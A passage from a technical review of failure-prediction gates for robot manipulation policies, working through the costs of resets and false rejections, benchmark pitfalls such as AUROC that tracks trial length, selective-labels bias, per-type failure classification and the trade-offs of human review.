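A failed trial needs a reset whether or not the gate stops it, so the gate saves only the remaining running time. If p is the failure prevalence, d the share of failures stopped, c the cost of one step, T_f the length of a failed trial and t_d the average step at which the gate stops one, then

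saving per trial = p × d × c × (T_f − t_d)

A false rejection costs more. The robot needs a reset that it would not have needed, and must then complete the task from the start, at an average cost of C₀. In return, it avoids the rest of the interrupted trial. If t_r is the average step of a false rejection and T_s the length those good trials would have had, then

cost of one false rejection = 1 + C₀ − c × (T_s − t_r)

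With a false-rejection rate of f, the cost per trial is (1 − p) × f times this amount. Setting it equal to the saving gives the break-even rate:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / [1 + C₀ − c × (T_s − t_r)]

The team applied this to a simple monitor that measures the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre. They set its threshold so that it stopped 5% of good trials in validation data. The table gives the monitor's results with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus.

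| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Failure prevalence, p | 13.72% |
| Failures stopped, d | 87.9% |
| Length of a failed trial, T_f | 220 steps |
| Average step of a correct stop, t_d | 133 |
| Average step of a false rejection, t_r | 61.9 |
| Length those good trials would have had, T_s | 116 steps |
| Cost per step, c | 0.1 / 97 = 0.00103 resets |
| Cost of completing a task without the gate, C₀ | 0.2972 resets |

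Stopping a failure saves 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. A false rejection costs 1 + 0.297 − 0.056, or about 1.24 resets. The break-even rate is therefore

f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.241 = 1.01%

On new trials, the monitor's false-rejection rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 trials, it would stop about 121 of the 137 failures, saving 10.8 resets, and about 63 of the 863 successes, losing 77.7. Spread over the 800 trials that succeed without interruption, the net loss of about 67 resets adds 0.0835 resets per completed task (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139), a 28% increase over running without a gate.

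About 66% of this monitor's alarms are correct, which is too low to justify stopping on every alarm. With C_R at 1.24 and C_M at 0.09, a stop is worthwhile under the basic rule only if the chance of failure is at least 93%.

Better detection would not help much. With the same costs, an ideal detector that stopped every failure at its first step would be worth using only if its false-rejection rate stayed below a limit of 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT, or 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the good trials would have lasted. For the picking arm, where 5% of trials fail, the limit would be about 1% if trial lengths and costs were the same as OpenVLA-OFT's.

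Monitors with apparently low error rates can exceed these limits. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares the objects a policy attends to with those in a successful trial. In simulation it stopped 87% to 100% of failures and 3% to 5% of successes, saving 39% to 72% of the time spent on failing trials. With OpenVLA-OFT, 11.5% of trials failed and the monitor stopped 5 of 115 successes, or 4.3%. The paper does not price a reset. With RESCUE's prices and trial lengths, and 11.5% of trials failing, even an ideal detector would have to stop fewer than 3% of successes to stay within the limit.

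### How the monitors compared with never intervening

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested four kinds of monitor. On LIBERO-Plus, none had a clearly lower cost than never intervening, with either policy. A monitor modelled on SAFE, which reads the policy's internal features, ranked failures well. But the version with the highest reported cost stopped 26.5% of good trials on average, against a target of 5%, and added about 0.50 resets per completed task. Another monitor, which measured disagreement between π0.5's sampled actions, stopped only 2.3% of good trials and still had a slightly positive estimated cost.

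The team then compared cost with five measures of detection and timing, including three forms of AUROC. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the monitors did better than the reference in 61 of 75 comparisons on these measures, but none of the 15 did better on cost than never intervening. Many of the comparisons share data, so they are not independent tests, but the contrast is still large. A perfect monitor with access to the true outcomes passed every test, including the one on cost, so it was possible to pass the cost test.

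Comparison with random alarms is a much easier test to pass. Five of the 15 combinations had a lower cost than random alarms at the same rate, but so did a deliberately reversed monitor on all four of the team's test sets for it.

Choosing each threshold to minimise cost did not make the monitors useful either. In five of eight cases, the threshold with the lowest cost on the validation data raised no alarms on the test data. Switching from a reset to the scripted recovery reduced the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but the resulting cost was still not clearly below that of never intervening.

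In three of six tests with the weakened policies, which failed often, using the SAFE-style monitor took fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, at a failure prevalence of 34%. This fits the formula, because p / (1 − p) rises from 0.16 at OpenVLA-OFT's prevalence to 0.52 at 34%.

### When AUROC measures the length of a trial

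Failed trials in LIBERO run until the time limit, so a detector could identify them by counting steps. SAFE's main comparison guards against this. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a step-counting score, and its AUROC was 1.000 on all 18 validation splits and on three sets of unseen tasks.

This score gives no warning during a trial, because at step 100 every trial still running has the same count, whether it will succeed at step 110 or run until the time limit. Any score that tends to rise with time can get a higher AUROC from the same effect if researchers take its maximum over the whole trial. When the team used only an early part of each trial, with a separate cutoff for each task, the gripper monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

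The problem also affects tests of software agents. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends comparing a predictor's AUROC with that of scores based only on run length, task difficulty or model ability. It also recommends computing AUROC among repeated runs of the same task, so that a predictor gets no credit for recognising hard tasks.

A fixed time limit can still make a reasonable gate. The team tested a rule that stopped every OpenVLA-OFT trial at step 168, by which time most successful trials had finished. The rule added 0.0038 resets per completed task, with a 95% interval that included zero, compared with 0.0835 for the gripper monitor. A shorter time limit is therefore worth trying before training a failure predictor, since it may save much of the time that a predictor would.

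### When resets are cheap

The case against stopping depends strongly on the weight given to a reset. RESCUE's main results count one reset as equal to ten successful trials of median length. The team also tried lower weights, and the gripper monitor still added 0.055 resets per completed task when a reset counted as two such trials.

Extending their formula with the same error rates and timings shows that the monitor saves something only if a reset costs less than about 78% of what a median successful trial costs. That is realistic for a robot that only has to lift its arm and try again, but not for one that needs a person to walk over and rearrange the scene.

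In *Optimal decision making in robotic assembly and other trial-and-error tasks*, Watson and Correll (2023) studied a robot that lost little by restarting. Their industrial arm pushed and twisted a bearing into a tight hole, and a network used the forces at the arm's wrist to predict whether the attempt would fail. When the network predicted failure, the arm started again. The average time to a successful insertion fell from 101.6 to 83.4 seconds (about 18%), with 120 completed insertions under each method.

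Watson and Correll calculate the expected time as the average time per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed without a stop. False rejections reduce that share, so the robot needs more attempts, but the model adds no time for restarting. About half of the robot's attempts failed, partly because they deliberately added errors to the starting position. They find that the benefit shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%, which agrees with RESCUE. They suggest training the predictor during normal work and letting it stop the robot only once the formula predicts that stopping will save time. The error rates for that calculation must come from trials that the predictor did not interrupt.

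Their formula also assumes that the robot can always restart. None of their attempts ended with a jammed part or a collision, and they note that the formula would not hold if such failures were possible.

Milder responses than a full reset can reduce the loss from a false alarm. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tests a lightweight recovery for VLAs, triggered by a failure predictor. In a separate test on 2,772 recorded π0.5 trials, of which 135 failed, the predictor flagged 80% of failures and 2.0% of successes. With a lower threshold, it flagged 96% and 6.1%. The lower threshold would catch about 22 more failures but raise about 108 more false alarms, or about five for each extra failure caught. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a failure is more than five times the loss from an unnecessary recovery. With RESCUE's full reset, the benefit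 is only about 7% of the loss from a false rejection.

### Adding the cost of damage

RESCUE does not account for damage, and all of its failures were simulated timeouts. A robot that hovers over a cup until time runs out wastes a little time, but one that knocks the cup off the table also breaks something. The paper does not calculate how damage would change its result, but its formula is easy to extend.

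Suppose every failure that runs to its end causes damage worth D resets, and the gate prevents this damage whenever it stops a failure. Each correct stop then saves 0.0897 + D. Damage also makes a false rejection more expensive, because the robot has to try again and the new attempt may fail. Completing a task involves an average of p / (1 − p) = 0.159 failures without a gate, so C₀ rises by 0.159 × D. At the monitor's actual false-rejection rate of 7.25%, it breaks even when

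0.159 × 0.879 × (0.0897 + D) = 0.0725 × (1.241 + 0.159 × D)

which gives D ≈ 0.60. If a reset takes one minute of a person's time, the average failure would need to cause damage worth only about 36 seconds of that time. The same monitor with π0.5 stopped only 52% of failures, and its break-even point is higher, at about 1.36 resets.

So modest damage is enough to reverse the result if the stops prevent it. The monitor's correct alarms came at step 133 on average, which may be too late to prevent the damage. The table shows how the break-even point for OpenVLA-OFT changes if a stop prevents the damage only some of the time.

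| Stopped failures in which the gate prevents the damage | Break-even damage per failure |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.60 resets |
| Half | 1.3 resets |
| A quarter | 3.3 resets |
| Fewer than about 8% | No amount is enough |

In the last row, the gate causes more damage than it prevents, because each false rejection leads to another attempt with its own risk of failure.

D is an average over all failures. If only one failure in ten causes damage, as with the picking arm's collisions, the damage from each would have to be equivalent to about six resets, assuming the gate stops these failures as often as others. A collision may also end a trial early, which would give the gate less time to raise an alarm and reduce the running time that a stop could save.

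Given these calculations, RESCUE's result is strong evidence against stopping a reliable robot to save a little time when resets are slow. It is much weaker evidence against stopping a robot whose failures break things. The 7.25% false-rejection rate that makes the monitor a poor time-saver could be acceptable there.

### Recording the costs on a physical robot

The costs used in RESCUE are assumptions, but engineers can measure many of the real ones. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) did this in *Practice Is Not Free* with a low-cost robot arm that practised moving a cube into a tray and back. For each attempt, their software recorded the task, the starting position, the outcome, the time taken, the joint movement and the number of times a person stepped in.

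Joint movement serves as a rough measure of wear. The software adds up how far every joint turns between successive time steps, in either direction:

joint travel = Σ |current angle − previous angle|

Telrandhe and Sharma have not yet checked this measure against motor current or temperature. A sudden stop or a hard impact could also cause wear that joint travel doesn't capture.

They compared two rules over 51 minutes of robot time. The first had the robot request help only when the cube was out of reach. The second also had it request help after two failures in a row. The second rule acts like a simple gate because it stops the robot from making another attempt that might have succeeded, though neither rule uses a learned predictor.

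| Cost per success | Help only when out of reach | Also after two failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot time, including returning to the start position | 50 s | 57 s |
| Joint travel | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human time | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

According to the detailed records, the second rule's avoidable stops accounted for only 0.8 of the 10.4 extra seconds of human time, although the rule looks worse by every measure. Of the rest, 7.1 seconds went on retrieving cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, including one 130-second repair, and 2.5 seconds went on setting up. There were only five sessions, and the difference in success rates between the rules was not statistically significant.

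Stopping after two failures was unlikely to help, because a reset did not make success noticeably more likely. In the records, the robot succeeded in 8 of the 13 cube placements (62%) it tried immediately after a failed one, about the same as its overall rate of 60%.

Telrandhe and Sharma turned this into a rule based on costs. The robot should ask for help only if

(success rate from a fresh start − success rate now) × 50 s > λ × 8.8 s

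Here 50 seconds is the robot time per success, 8.8 seconds is the time a requested reset took, and λ is the value of a second of human time relative to a second of robot time. At λ = 1, a reset would have to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points. When they replayed the rule on the recorded attempts with values of λ from 0.05 to 4, it never triggered a request for help at any of the 10 points where it had a choice. They have not yet run it on the robot.

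The recorded times also show how much the result depends on λ. A typical successful placement took 23.8 seconds, about 2.7 times as long as a requested reset. If robot and human time were equally valuable, this ratio would be well above the 1.28 at which RESCUE's gripper monitor breaks even. If a second of human time were worth more than about 2.1 seconds of robot time, the ratio would fall below 1.28. This comparison is only an illustration, because it combines error rates from one robot with times from another. The 130-second repair took as long as about 15 requested resets, so including such repairs in the average reset time would make stopping look less worthwhile.

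Early stopping would also save less time on this arm than in RESCUE's simulations, where every failure ran to the time limit. Of the 19 failed placements, 11 ended sooner than a typical successful one, usually because the cube landed beside the tray. Only seven ran close to the 48-second limit, and a gate meant to save time would need to flag those early. If the aim is instead to keep the cube within reach, the gate would need to intervene before the gripper opens.

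## Measuring false rejections for each type of failure

A falsely rejected trial has no true failure type, because it would have succeeded. If the picking arm's gate predicts a collision and stops the arm, but the cup would have reached the tray, there was no collision to count. Engineers can instead group false rejections by the failure type that the gate predicted or, if the gate consists of separate checks, by the check that fired first.

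Counting false rejections for each type of failure is useful because the predicted type determines the robot's response. If the predicted failure is a missed grasp, an arm might reopen its gripper and try again, while a predicted collision might make it lock its joints until someone comes to look.

### What each type of alarm costs

Engineers need four quantities for each type:

- The false-rejection rate is the share of would-be successful trials in which this type of alarm fires first.
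- The response cost is what the robot loses by responding when nothing was wrong.
- The prevalence is the share of all trials that would fail in this way.
- The miss cost is the extra loss from letting such a failure run instead of stopping it.

Because each stopped trial counts only under its first alarm, the rates for the separate types add up to the gate's overall false-rejection rate.

Suppose that grasp, drop and collision alarms fire first on 3%, 2% and 4% of the picking arm's 950 successes, and that each false alarm wastes 10, 30 and 180 seconds respectively. Suppose also that each alarm catches 80% of the failures of its own type. All of these figures are invented.

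| | Grasp | Drop | Collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes stopped, on average | 28.5 | 19 | 38 |
| Response cost | 10 s | 30 s | 180 s |
| Time lost to false rejections | 285 s | 570 s | 6,840 s |
| Failures caught | 24 of 30 | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 46% | 39% | 10% |
| Break-even miss cost | 12 s | 48 s | 1,710 s |

The gate's false rejections waste 7,695 seconds in total. Collision alarms make up 44% of the false rejections but 89% of the lost time. Halving the false collision alarms would save 3,420 seconds, compared with about 140 seconds for halving the false grasp alarms.

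The last row applies the earlier cost-based threshold rule to whole classes of alarm. If p is the overall failure prevalence, f the false-rejection rate for one type, r its response cost, q its prevalence and d the share of those failures that the gate catches, then

break-even miss cost = (1 − p) × f × r / (q × d)

For collisions this is 0.95 × 0.04 × 180 / (0.005 × 0.8) = 1,710 seconds, or 28.5 minutes. If a collision stops the arm for an hour, the collision alarm saves 14,400 seconds and wastes 6,840, so it is well worth having. If the arm needs only ten minutes of attention, the alarm wastes more time than it saves.

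Switching off the collision check might not recover all 6,840 seconds, because some of those 38 trials might set off another alarm later. If ten of them triggered a false drop alarm, the saving would fall by 300 seconds. Engineers can measure this loss only by letting trials run to the end and recording every alarm.

### How much a few failures can show

The arm's 950 successes are enough to estimate the false rejection rate fairly well, but its 50 failures give a poor estimate of the miss rate, especially once engineers divide them by type. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the invented results, assuming independent trials.

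| | False-rejection rate | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp | 3% (2.0% to 4.3%) | 6 of 30 (8% to 39%) |
| Drop | 2% (1.2% to 3.1%) | 3 of 15 (4% to 48%) |
| Collision | 4% (about 3% to 5.5%) | 1 of 5 (0.5% to 72%) |

Even if the gate had caught all five collisions, its true miss rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that it misses no more than 5%, engineers would need 59 collisions without a miss, which would take the arm about 11,800 trials. This requirement is stricter than the 1/(N + 1) limit, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

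Merging rare types of failure is one way to get more failures in each class. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, repeatedly merged the two smallest failure classes until every class held at least 5% of the failures. The rule uses only how common each class is, so nobody can choose the grouping that makes the results look best. But a class can meet the 5% threshold and still have too few failures to be useful. Collisions are 10% of the picking arm's failures, so the rule would leave them as a separate class of five. On one benchmark, the merged classes still had as few as six failures, and Podolinsky and colleagues left that benchmark out of their accuracy figures.

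Merging also makes sense only for failure types that need a similar response and have similar consequences when missed. If engineers combine 15 drops and 5 collisions, and the gate catches all 20, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most 14% of the combined class. But collisions are only a quarter of that class, so a gate within this limit could still miss more than half of them. For rare and serious failures, it is better to keep the class separate, report the wide interval, and stage or simulate more examples.

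### How stopping a trial hides the gate's mistakes

When a gate stops the robot, no one can observe whether the action would have succeeded, so a false rejection looks the same as a correct one. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines selective labels as outcomes whose availability depends on an earlier decision, and relates the problem to verification bias in medicine, where doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they chose to test.

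A stopped trial is harder to label than an untested patient. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that come into existence only if the case goes ahead. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, and a later test may show which. A stopped trial never produces an outcome, so reviewing the video cannot show for certain whether it would have succeeded.

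Engineers can label stopped trials as failures or discard them, but either choice distorts the next training set. With the gate running on the picking arm, 1,000 trials produce 10 missed failures, 40 correct stops and about 86 false rejections. If engineers label every stop as a failure, failures appear to make up 13.6% of trials instead of 5%, and 63% of the recorded failures are really successes. A predictor trained on these labels would learn the old gate's mistakes. If engineers discard the stopped trials, the apparent failure rate drops to 1.1%, and the gate may seem unnecessary.

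Lenders have the same difficulty with applicants they turn down. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes their usual remedy, "reject inference", which fills in the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from approved applicants. The robotics equivalent would be to estimate the outcome of a stopped trial from similar completed ones.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when a decision determines which outcomes are observed, even if the data include everything that influenced that decision. For example, a gate with a fixed threshold stops every trial that scores above it, so there are no completed trials with high scores to reweight. Any estimate for the stopped trials has to extrapolate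 from lower scores, and the robot's records cannot show whether the extrapolation is right.

### Finding out what a stopped trial would have done

In shadow mode every trial finishes, so engineers can compare the time, type and score of each alarm with the outcome. They can also see later alarms and recalculate the error rates for any threshold. The drawback is that failures the gate would have stopped also happen. In 1,000 trials, the picking arm would have 40 of these, including four collisions.

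Separate runs with and without the gate can also show how many task completions the gate prevents. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports such a comparison for a robot arm whose protective stop locks its joints. On 180 runs with deliberate faults, the stop reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 (46.11%) to 19 (10.56%) and the number that completed the task from 12 (6.67%) to 10 (5.56%). Because only 12 runs completed the task without the stop, the comparison contains very few successes that a gate could wrongly reject.

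After shadow testing, engineers can let the gate stop the robot but override a random share of its low-hazard rejections. Suppose they override 20% of the picking arm's grasp alarms. In 10,000 trials the gate would raise about 525 such alarms, and the arm would continue after 105 of them. If 57 of those trials succeed, the estimated number of false grasp rejections is 57 / 0.2 = 285, with a sampling error of roughly 65 either way. The other 48 trials would end in missed grasps that the gate would have prevented.

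The software has to choose at random which flagged trials to release. A person who releases only the trials that look safe will see too many successes and overestimate false rejections. If the chance of release varies with the score, the software must record that chance so that engineers can weight each released trial by the inverse of that chance. Engineers also need estimates for the other types of failure, because the denominator of every rate is the number of trials that would have succeeded, including those that other alarms stopped.

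Releasing a fifth of the collision alarms would usually be unacceptable. Re-running the task from the same starting position, as in the drone trials described earlier, is safer if the second attempt uses low speed or soft objects. But one re-run cannot show whether the original alarm was correct. If a cup's position gives the arm a 50% chance of failure, half of all correct alarms there would look false after one re-run. Repeated re-runs measure the risk at that position, which helps in setting a threshold, but they cannot show what would have happened in the stopped trial.

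Branching in a simulator, as in RESCUE, allows more exact comparisons. It suits collisions best, because simulated collisions do no damage. The result depends on whether the simulated arm fails in the same ways as the real one.

### When a recorded success was really a failure

All of these methods need correct outcomes, because failures recorded as successes make correct alarms look like false rejections. Let s be the share of recorded successes that actually failed, d the share of those hidden failures that the gate stops, and f its true false-rejection rate. Then

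apparent false-rejection rate = (1 − s) × f + s × d

A modest share of wrong labels can add more to the apparent false rejection rate than the gate's real errors do. Suppose the gate rejects 5% of true successes (f) and catches 80% of failures (d). If 2% of the episodes labeled as successes are actually failures, the apparent false rejection rate rises to 6.5%. In Bedi's peg-insertion data, where 31.8% of the episodes flagged as successes were deliberately provoked failures, the same gate would appear to reject 29% of successes.

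Wrong labels can also distort the comparison between failure types, because a success check may miss one type more often than the others. Suppose the picking arm's check tests only whether the gripper opened above the tray, and in 19 of its 950 recorded successes the cup actually fell off the edge. If the drop alarm catches 80% of these falls, its apparent false-rejection rate rises from 2% to about 3.6%. The grasp and collision rates hardly change, so engineers might make the drop alarm less sensitive even though it works better than its measured rate suggests.

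An automatic label checker can also mislabel true successes as failures. On held-out peg insertions, Bedi's classifier using joint data did this to about 19% of the true successes, compared with 1% for the classifier using the final camera image. Engineers who relied on the joint data to relabel their trials would therefore count some false rejections as correct alarms. It is safer to use a sensor that records the result directly, and to check a random sample of trials without alarms as well as those with them.

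People can also disagree about what counts as a success. *SafeManip* (2026) presents a safety monitor for robot manipulation, tested on successful human demonstrations. The monitor reported violations at a rate of 0.73%, and human review supported its alarms. According to the paper, a rate of exactly zero would be suspicious, because the operators sometimes clipped fixtures or set objects down hard. An alarm on such a trial is false if the gate is meant to ensure task completion but correct if it is meant to prevent damage, so engineers have to decide what the gate is for before they count false alarms.

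### How often the predicted type is right

Podolinsky and colleagues built a monitor, VLA-TuG, that predicts both a failure and its type. A small network takes the VLA's internal features as input at each step. One output scores the risk of failure, and another classifies the failure as one of ten types, such as a failed grasp or the wrong object. For failed trials, the team trained the risk score only on the part before the failure began. The alternative ways of labelling failed trials reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average in one set of simulated tasks.

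Some types of failure were much more common than others. On LIBERO-X, a benchmark with altered tasks and scenes, the robot acted on the wrong object in 37% of 1,258 failures and failed to press a button properly in 1.5%. In tests on a real arm, 57% of 254 failures were failed grasps. Always predicting a failed grasp on the real arm would be right more than half the time, so the team reported balanced accuracy across the types.

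The table shows how often the predicted failure type was correct at the first alarm, after the team merged the rarest types. This merging left seven classes for LIBERO-X and five for the real robot.

| Test | First choice correct | Random guess | Among top three | Random guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-X, familiar tasks | 34% | 14% | 65% | 43% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 26% | 14% | 60% | 43% |
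| Real robot, familiar tasks | 54% | 20% | 88% | 60% |
| Real robot, new task | 22% | 20% | 70% | 60% |

The features contain some information about the failure type, but on an unfamiliar real task the top prediction was barely better than guessing. Google's Gemini model generated the labels from the videos, so some of the error may come from incorrect labels.

These results cover only real failures. The team trained the type output on failed trials and gave it no "nothing wrong" option, so it assigns one of the ten types even to a false alarm. Per-type counts of false rejections therefore show which response the robot would have made, but little about what caused the gate's error. The low accuracy also makes random releases riskier, because some trials flagged as missed grasps would end in a worse failure.

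Podolinsky and colleagues suggest responding to the riskiest of the three most likely types of failure. This guards against mistaking a serious failure for a minor one, but it can waste a lot of time. The picking arm has only three failure types, so every alarm would trigger the 180-second collision response. The time lost to false rejections would double, from 7,695 to 15,390 seconds.

The type of failure also affects how much work is lost when the robot stops. On LIBERO-X, wrong-object failures began after 5.8 seconds on average, and placement failures after 21.9 seconds. A false alarm for a placement failure may therefore interrupt a trial that is nearly finished, and the penalty for stopping should include that lost work.

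### Guarantees on both kinds of error

Podolinsky and colleagues also set thresholds that limit both false alarms and late or missed detections. Their method, Learn-then-Test, calculates how likely a possible threshold's results on the calibration trials would be if the threshold broke either limit. It accepts only thresholds for which this probability is very low, and returns none if no threshold passes.

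The method often returned no answer, even though each calibration set had 92 to 120 failures and 66 to 90 successes. It could not certify a false-rejection rate of 10% in any of the 14 LIBERO-X runs, whatever the detection rate. When the limit was raised to 20% and at least 35% of failures had to be detected early, it certified 7 of the 14 runs. All seven met both requirements on familiar tasks. On new tasks, five met the false-rejection limit and four met the detection requirement. A conformal threshold that always returned an answer stayed within the 20% limit in 57% of runs on familiar tasks and 21% on new ones.

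Separate guarantees for each type of failure would need far more data. The team required a p-value below 0.0025 at each of its starting thresholds. With five recorded collisions, all caught early, the highest detection rate the method could certify is about 30%.

The guarantees also give less assurance that an individual alarm is correct when failures are rare. At the failure prevalence in these tests, the 20% and 35% limits imply that at least 71% of alarms are correct. At the picking arm's prevalence of 5%, they guarantee only that at least 8% are correct.

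### Which sensors can tell the types apart

A predicted failure type can be reliable only if the robot's sensors record what distinguishes it from other types. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested this in simulation. They deliberately caused three kinds of failure, with 2,000 examples of each, and trained classifiers to identify the cause using data from different sensors.

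| Kind of failure | Sensor | Cause identified | Always guessing the commonest cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object slips during a lift | Wrist force and gripper readings | 98.6% | 34.7% |
| Object slips during a lift | Camera, best classifier | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Robot cannot find the object | Camera | 91.0% | 31.5% |
| Object cannot go into the container | Camera | 99.8% | 39.7% |

The last figure fell to 60.5% when the camera angle changed. One of the causes of failure moved the container, and the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the picture. Pathak and Krishna accept a score only if it falls to chance when they shuffle the labels, persists in new views and scenes, and comes from training and test trials that were simulated in separate runs.

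The contrast between force and camera data comes partly from the simulation's design. The slips were caused by a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface, and the simulator renders none of these. A real camera might show an arm sagging under load. Because every trial had already failed, the experiment measures how well sensors distinguish causes of failure and gives no false-rejection rate. It does suggest that a camera-only gate may detect that a lift looks wrong without identifying which response would help.

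Responding to the wrong cause can be worse than gathering more evidence. In the paper's cost model, the right repair costs 1 unit and a wrong one costs 11, including the repair that follows. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it costs 11 − 10p on average. Reading another sensor costs 0.5 units, so it lowers the average cost if it makes the diagnosis more accurate by over 5 percentage points. Asking a person costs 3 units. With a scripted helper who is right 80% of the time, asking is better than acting only when p is below about 59%.

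Pathak and Krishna also gave the task to six open vision-language models. When given camera frames, none of the models identified the causes of slips more accurately than always guessing the most common cause. When given ten lines of text summarising the force readings, four of the six did, with 46% to 54% correct compared with 40% for always guessing the most common cause. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right, so engineers would have to measure p for each type of failure on trials with known causes.

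### Weighting failures by severity

In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) builds severity into training instead of the response. A simulated wheeled robot crosses an arena with eight obstacles. Straying from the path has a cost of 1, a near miss 5 and a collision 25, and a training sample with cost c gets the weight 1 + 2c. An adaptive version raises the weight further when the robot is moving fast, is close to an obstacle or has uncertain sensor readings.

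| Training of a logistic regression | Near misses caught | Safe samples flagged | Cost of missed failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal total weight for failures and non-failures | 85.1% | 14.3% | 1,940 |
| Weighted by severity | 98.5% | 33.3% | 313 |
| Adaptive weights | 99.8% | 49.9% | 82 |

The last column leaves out the cost of false alarms, whose number more than tripled from the first row to the third. The test data also understates how many there would be in practice, because it kept only 30,000 of about 271,000 safe samples. At the original proportions, moving from the first row to the second would add about 10,300 false alarms in each test fold and save 1,627 units. That change is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs less than about 0.16 units, or a sixth of the cost of a path deviation. Moving from the second row to adaptive weights is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs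 less than about 0.03 units. These limits are per sample, and one stop could cover many overlapping samples, so the limit for a whole stop would be higher.

Ferzana also compared the two weighted versions at the same false-alarm rate of about 33%. Adaptive weighting then caught 98.6% of near misses and fixed weighting caught 98.4%, so nearly all of adaptive weighting's advantage had come from raising more alarms. The comparison omits the unweighted version in the first row. Severity weighting slightly lowered AUROC, from 0.943 to 0.934, which suggests that much of the first improvement also came from a more cautious threshold.

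The main simulation produced no collisions, so Ferzana weakened the robot's obstacle avoidance in 600 further episodes, of which 108 ended in a collision. Severity weights caught 96.6% of the samples that preceded a collision and flagged 41.3% of safe ones. Adaptive weights caught 98.4% and flagged 79.9%. The adaptive version therefore caught 24 more pre-collision samples, along with many more near misses, but raised roughly 20,000 more false alarms. Ferzana considers this defensible only where a collision would be catastrophic.

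A further test uses data from a real wall-following robot but contains no failures. The data record which way the robot moved. Ferzana treated driving forward as normal, slight turns as path deviations and sharp right turns as near misses. The weighted model caught every sharp turn, up from 68%, but as Ferzana says, a sharp turn is a successful manoeuvre. Stopping the robot before one would not prevent a failure. The score may be too high even for predicting turns, because neighbouring samples share most of their sensor readings and the test split them at random between training and evaluation. The test gives no evidence about false rejections on a physical robot.

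### Comparing gates at the same rejection rate

A gate that rejects more actions will usually prevent more accidents, even if it picks the wrong ones. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by making every gate in its comparison reject the same share of actions. The paper's own gate, Safe-Guard, estimates risk from a proposed action chunk and images that the robot's policy generates of the likely result. If the risk is too high, the arm backs away a short distance and the policy tries again.

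In simulation with randomised scenes, 27.5% of 80 trials without a gate contained a hazard. Rejecting actions at random reduced this to 25.0%, and Safe-Guard reduced it to 10.0%. Task success was 78.8% without a gate, 77.5% with random rejections and 82.5% with Safe-Guard. In a test of 400 trials, the share with a hazard fell from 27.0% to 10.8% with Safe-Guard and to 15.3% with a monitor modelled on ContactGuard.

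Shan and colleagues also compared Safe-Guard with a geometric check that knows the exact position of every object. The check reduced the number of trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11, but it reduced the number in which an object lost its support only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard reduced the number of trials with lost support to 25. A geometric check can detect that an arm's path crosses a table, but not that a cup is slipping out of the gripper. Engineers who looked only at the total number of hazards might not notice that the check prevented few drops.

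Two gates with the same rejection rate can have different false-rejection rates, because a better gate rejects more real hazards. The team therefore replayed every proposed chunk to see what it would have done. Safe-Guard rejected 82.0% of hazardous chunks with a false-alarm rate of 5.3%, and the ContactGuard-style monitor rejected 69.9% with a rate of 5.4%. These rates combine all hazard types, while the separate figures for contacts and lost support count only hazards prevented. Measuring the full tradeoff for each type would also require dividing the replayed false alarms by type.

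A false rejection rate of 5.3% per chunk would stop about 42% of good trials if each trial had ten chunks, the errors were independent and every alarm ended the trial. The rate is acceptable in Safe-Guard because a single false alarm leads only to a short retreat. Three rejections in a row trigger a full stop, which should have its own row in a table of the consequences of false rejection.

On a real arm, the team staged three kinds of hazard. Safe-Guard reduced hazardous runs from 43 to 6 out of 60 and raised false alarms in 3 of 60 control runs. The 95% interval for that false-alarm rate is about 1% to 14%. The control runs had no obstacles, which probably made them easy to accept. Runs with an obstacle near the arm's path but not in it would be a harder test of false collision alarms.

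## Whether a learned gate should stop a robot without human review

A false rejection does less harm if a person can undo it. When the picking arm's gate stops a good grasp, someone watching the cameras may see that the gripper is well placed and let the arm carry on. That person may also notice if the gate has begun to stop every trial. Every trial they release runs to its end, so engineers learn its real outcome.

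The case for automatic stops is that some hazards leave no time to ask anyone, reviewers are expensive, and reviewers also make mistakes.

### What a reviewer adds and costs

Suppose the picking arm succeeds in 950 of 1,000 trials and fails in 50, and its gate stops 90% of the failures and 7% of the successes. The gate makes about 112 stops, of which 45 (40%) are correct. Suppose also that a person reviews each stop and decides correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the stop was correct.

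| Per 1,000 trials | No gate | Automatic stops | Stops with review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False rejections | 0 | 67 | 7 |
| Failures that run to their end | 50 | 5 | 9 or 10 |
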